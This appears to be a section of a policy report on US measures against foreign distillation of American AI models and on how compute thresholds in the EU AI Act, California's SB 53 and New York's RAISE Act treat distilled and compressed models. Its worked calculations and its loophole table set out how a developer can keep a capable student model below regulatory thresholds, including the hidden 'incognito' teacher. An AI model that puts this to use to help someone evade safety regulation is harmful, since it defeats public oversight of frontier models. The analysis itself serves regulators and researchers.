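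Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced that bill on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session the following week, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, a Washington think tank. The bill would require the government to assess foreign attacks on closed American models and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Companies on that list could face blocking sanctions, which freeze their assets and forbid Americans from doing business with them. They could also be added to BIS's Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology.

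In June, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to a larger one through an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The bill still had not passed on 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to act. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 has to start again.

Sanctions can penalize companies caught distilling models, but operators who already use false identities could still open accounts. The bill would therefore not fully close the loophole through which Chinese companies distil American models instead of training their own on restricted chips, although FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that it would.

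The October bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is more modest. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from normal sharing among open-source developers. The July bill would help companies compare what they see, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

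The US government can add companies to the Entity List without a new law. In March, IAPS recommended that it consider adding those that distil American models and using a 2022 law against intellectual property theft. In October, AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) likewise argued that the administration already had several tools.

Putting a company on the Entity List may achieve little. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Z.ai was already on the list when it released what NIST called the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, but it does not stop the company from publishing weights. If BIS's traditional view of cloud services is right, it also does not forbid American developers from letting the company query their models.

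Blocking sanctions would go further because they cover services as well as goods. The Treasury already uses sanctions to restrict some cloud services to Russia. Blocking sanctions could also affect payments from American companies to Chinese developers. The House committee reports that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users of their open-weight models to negotiate separate agreements, and American companies probably could not sign one with a developer under blocking sanctions.

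### The objection about ordinary research

In July, Michelle Lopes Maldonado supported H.R. 8283 but argued that it defines the offence too broadly. Maldonado (2026) explains in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that the definition relies heavily on violations of a developer's terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies, change often, and can forbid things that pose little or no security risk.

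A foreign university that trains a small model on a commercial model's answers, for example to test defences against distillation, could break such terms. One developer might allow the same experiment that another forbids. Maldonado would limit the offence to cases that combine deliberate account fraud with a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities, and would explicitly protect open-source development, academic research and security testing.

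This narrower definition would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described. It might miss a company that extracted a model's abilities through a few accounts in its own name, but the developer could easily close those accounts.

Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each company it lists, because the accusations would probably come from AI companies that compete with the accused. The September advisory on Chinese distillation supports this request because it gave impossible dates for some of DeepSeek's teacher models, and an error like that matters more if it can lead to sanctions.

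Another difficulty is that the US government has reasons to modify commercial models. Maldonado cites research in which such models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries, which gives the military a motive to retrain them to answer. Maldonado considers this clearly different from fraud because the government buys or licenses the models, but wants Congress to write the distinction into the bill.

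### What a smaller file changes

Compression makes a licence requirement for weights only slightly harder to enforce. A company that fears prosecution will apply for a licence whether its weights take up 2 TB or 500 GB. Someone willing to break the law can already carry the full file on a pocket-sized drive, so compressing it helps them little.

File size would matter more for weights stored abroad with permission. Under the 2025 rule, companies could have kept their best models in data centres across much of the world if they met the security requirements. Compression would speed up a theft there, as it would in the United States. If BIS brings back a control like 4E091, it should therefore set any limits on outgoing data by the size of the smallest useful version of the model.

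Distillation weakens the control because the student can fall outside the legal definition, a problem that better security cannot fix. BIS could lower the 10% limit, but a limit low enough to catch 10 billion tokens out of 20 trillion would also catch developers who legitimately use a closed model to write a tiny part of their training data. Rules against fraudulent access avoid this problem because they apply regardless of how much text the copier takes or how large the student is, but their success depends on identifying who is behind the accounts.

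None of these measures gives the United States control over weights that a foreign company publishes. The House committee describes breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The Chinese government has more direct power over releases by Chinese companies, and it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, which could keep future weights from spreading.

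## Training-compute thresholds and compressed models

The United States has dropped its export control on model weights, category 4E091, but three laws (the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) still use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Quantization doesn't change the compute used to train a model, so it cannot take the model below these laws' thresholds, but distillation can produce a capable student model whose training compute is far below them. The two state laws do not mention the compute used to train the teacher model, and the EU's position on it is unclear.

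### Why laws count training operations

Language models trained with more compute predict text more accurately, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve, but particular abilities are harder to forecast. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract, and arithmetic appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). Because nobody can predict everything a larger model will be able to do, lawmakers treat high training compute as a warning sign.

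Compute also has practical advantages. Developers plan training runs in advance, so they can tell a regulator roughly how many operations a run will use before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. The largest runs cost many millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in a single figure. The Commission still calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

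No agreed standard defines what training compute includes. Most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, in which the model learns from a large body of general text. Each law's definition therefore determines whether a teacher model's compute counts towards its student's total.

### The rules in late 2026

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23 operations | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | August 2025 |
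| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 operations | Testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | Similar, with faster incident reports and a public register of large developers | January 2027 |

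The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but its provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using other criteria in the Act. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, according to EUbusiness.

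California's threshold covers the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A model can therefore cross the threshold after pretraining. The law defines frontier developers by the computing power they have used for training, so someone who only quantizes a downloaded model seems to have no duties under it.

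### New York's lost clause on distillation

New York's legislature first tried to cover distilled models directly. The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

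Amendments to the bill removed both the clause on distillation and the dollar test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), matches California's almost word for word. Hochul had objected that the bill burdened large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was criticizing the bill as a whole, so her objection does not explain why the amendments removed the distillation clause in particular.

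Even the original bill would not have covered most developers that copied a rival's model. Its duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. A large company distilling its own best model would have had to comply, but not a newcomer distilling a rival's.

### A student below the thresholds

Suppose a developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, of which one billion are a teacher's answers. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this takes

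6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations

That is about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 2.7% of the American one. The student's training still exceeds 10^23 operations, so its provider would have the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation.

The teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Generating a billion tokens takes 2 × 10^20 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. The table shows the total compute under different rules for what counts.

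| What the law counts | Total operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The same, plus writing the teacher's answers | 2.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The same, plus training the teacher on 20 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same, but with a teacher whose training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

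Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers barely changes the student's total. To bring that total up to 10^25 operations, the teacher would have to write over 36 trillion tokens, more than twice the student's training text. A developer distilling its own model could instead compute the teacher's probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens of that text. That would add 3 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 5.7 × 10^24, still below the threshold. Only counting the teacher's own training would put the student over the threshold.

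New York's $5 million test would have had a similar weakness. Training this student takes about 2.5 million hours on H100 chips running at 30% of full speed. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that costs about $6 million, just over the threshold. But a developer that downloaded a finished base model and trained it only on the billion tokens of answers would pay about $400 for computing power.

### Synthetic data and modified models in the EU

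The AI Act counts compute more broadly than the state laws. Its recitals, which explain how to read the Act, include compute used for all activities meant to improve a model before release, such as "synthetic data generation". The 2 × 10^20 operations used to generate the teacher's answers therefore plausibly count. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher, which is separate from the compute used to generate its answers.

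If the Commission counted that training too, the student in the third row of the table would face the stricter duties for systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A different rule applies to companies that modify an existing model. The Commission generally presumes that a modification creates a new model, with its own provider, if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm blog post. For a model like the student above, a third is 9 × 10^23 operations, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Training it on a billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about a five-thousandth of that.

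Such a small modification can still greatly improve a model, as the 920 examples from DeepSeek-R1 did for one base model's mathematics. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission judges each case individually. It could therefore treat a small but effective modification as significant, but only if it found out about the change.

### Four loopholes and their repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways to get more ability from less training compute. They wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines, and the American threshold they discuss comes from the 2023 executive order, since revoked. That threshold was also 10^26 operations, so most of the analysis still applies.

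| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | A measurable general improvement once it uses about 14% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% |
| Reusing a trained model, including by distillation | Up to about 10× less compute | Cover the student if its teacher is above the threshold, or make the threshold ten times lower |
| Adding new parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the threshold to half, or to a fifth |
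| Using more compute for each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more per answer replaces about 100× in training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

California and New York have since addressed the fine-tuning problem by counting all fine-tuning compute toward their thresholds. The other three techniques still work under both laws.

Distillation can help a developer avoid the rules in two ways. The developer can use a model below the threshold to train a better one that also stays below it. Or the developer can train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private, and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos call this hidden teacher "incognito". SB 53 and RAISE already apply to models used only internally, so the hidden teacher would have to meet their rules. The student would still be outside the definition of a frontier model, and the developer would not have to publish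 a report on it under either law.

The evidence for a tenfold saving in compute is mixed. Pistillo and Villalobos base the figure partly on model size. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a smaller student doesn't necessarily match its teacher or need proportionally less compute. In some reinforcement learning experiments, new agents matched earlier ones with about a tenth of the training. In their most direct comparison for language models, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute for the same performance, a 2.5-fold saving.

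Lowering the EU threshold tenfold, to 10^24 operations, would bring in the 30-billion-parameter student, but lowering it by a factor of 2.5, to 4 × 10^24, would not. Neither cut would bring the student under the American laws.

A rule that covers every student of a large teacher needs no conversion factor, but without a minimum amount of teacher text it could cover almost any new model, because much of the web now includes text written by AI models. A minimum would have the same weakness as the 10% limit in 4E091, because it could exclude a student whose developer bought a few billion well-chosen tokens.

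Pistillo and Villalobos thought their fixes were manageable because they would affect few developers. At the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model with more than 10^24 operations. They also warned that this number could rise quickly because distillation is cheap. A team of six made Orca, one of their examples.

### Epoch AI's objections

In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argued that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. Google DeepMind has a stake in the question because it trains models covered by rules based on compute thresholds.

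One objection to using total training compute is that it counts all operations equally, although different kinds bring very different gains. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, scored 77% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o further in reasoning, which probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would hardly have changed the score.

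The usual total also omits work that improves a model. Besides distillation, Epoch points to reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and models that produce or filter training data. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining it. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's measured performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

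A model can also become more capable after release without any increase in its training compute. It can solve more problems when it has a web browser, a coding environment or more computing time per task.

Counting more kinds of compute could address only part of this. Regulators could include the compute used for teachers, synthetic data and reward models, although developers would have to keep records of it. Regulators would also need to know how much each kind of compute improves a model, which researchers do not yet understand well. Customers often add tools and extra thinking time themselves, so the developer cannot include these in a figure it reports before release.

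### The threshold as a first filter

Epoch AI does not conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. New capabilities will probably continue to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so a threshold can identify which models to examine even if it is a poor predictor of their abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise recommends using a threshold as "a filter and a trigger" for closer scrutiny.

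On this view, a distilled student is a poor counterexample. Its teacher has already crossed the threshold, and the teacher's developer has already had to assess the dangerous abilities that the student might acquire. California's legislature knowingly chose this approach to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it stated in SB 53 that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. An earlier version was broader. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's authors responded to opponents partly by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold.

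A threshold lowered to keep covering the same capabilities would soon apply to many models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch estimates, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, roughly the compute used for the 30-billion-parameter student. Each cut would bring in smaller developers and give regulators more models to examine.

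The defence works well for finding new dangers, which is the main aim of these laws. It does little to limit the spread of known dangers, because assessing the teacher model does not put safeguards on a student model that someone else publishes.

Kimi K3 is a harder case for the defence, because it was close to the frontier in coding when it was released. The earlier estimate of its training compute, about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, is just above the EU threshold but far below the one in SB 53. On that estimate, the law would not have covered one of the strongest coding models of mid-2026, although K3 was well behind the best closed models at cyber work.

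Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. A model trained on biological data can be dangerous with far less training compute than a general language model. The revoked US executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of the three current laws has such a threshold.

Updating the American thresholds will take time. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but the legislature must adopt any change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The review is meant to keep the definition focused on frontier models. As training runs grow, the department could recommend a higher threshold, which would exclude more student models from the definition.

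### If the student's developer will not cooperate

A developer that wants to sell its model to large companies has reasons to answer a regulator's questions, but one that copied a rival's model through false accounts does not. For each of four ways of deciding which models a law covers, the table shows what an authority could find out without help from the student model's developer.

| Basis for the duty | What outsiders can find out | Where it fails |
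|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of parameters, if the weights are public | The number of training tokens is usually secret |
| Capability tests | What the model does in tests, if it is public or on sale | A model used only in private is out of reach |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Published accounts, or records from cloud companies | Small companies fall below the limit |
| Descent from a covered teacher | Account records held by the teacher's developer | The records may not show who used the answers |

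Compute thresholds depend heavily on developers' cooperation. Anyone can count K3's parameters, but the estimate of its training compute rests on an assumed number of tokens. California's review has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which is difficult when the rule is based on a number only the developer knows.

Capability tests depend least on how a model was trained. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 soon after Z.ai released it, and could have done so whatever the model's training compute or origin. But by the time an agency can download a distilled model, everyone else can too, and the weights cannot be recalled. Agencies can still use the results to warn defenders or to support a restriction on companies that host the model.

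Tests can also miss abilities that appear later. Goemans and colleagues point out that outsiders often build better software around a model than its developer tried before release. A government might also combine a model with classified data that no outside tester has. Because nobody can establish a model's absolute limit, Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask what a person with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. For a student that runs on a single graphics card, the tests would have to allow for many cheap attempts.

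Rules based on a company's size are easier to check. New York's law will require large developers to register, disclose certain owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, so rivals and journalists can see who is missing. A rule that depended only on size could also cover every model a large company trains, including small student models and teacher models that it never releases. SB 53 and RAISE do not go that far, because their revenue test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

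Company-size thresholds are poorly suited to regulating independent copiers, because a company with ten employees can train a student model and publish it without coming near $500 million in revenue. Spending thresholds have the same weakness when someone else has already paid for the base model, which is the expensive part of the work. Lower thresholds would cover more copiers, but also many ordinary start-ups and research groups.

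Duties that extend to any model derived from a regulated one address distillation most directly, but it is hardest to prove that they apply. A quantized copy is fairly easy to trace, because its weights remain close to the original's and anyone with both files can compare them. A distilled student model has different weights, so to show where its abilities came from, an authority would need records of the queries, evidence of who controlled the accounts, and some reason to think that the answers were used to train this particular model. Similar writing or similar mistakes are weaker evidence, since two models may have learned from the same public text.

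A model's descent from the original teacher also becomes harder to trace with each generation. Once a student's weights are public, another developer can distil it privately, and the original teacher's developer has no record of those queries. A rule could cover all later descendants, but the authority would then have to prove each distillation in the chain.

Some measures apply to other companies that handle the model. Goemans and colleagues recommend rules for cloud deployment and for the systems that companies build around models. Without any help from the developer, a government could require cloud providers to stop hosting a student that had failed a capability test. This would make large-scale use harder, but it would not affect someone who runs a 4-bit copy of the 30-billion-parameter student on a gaming card at home.
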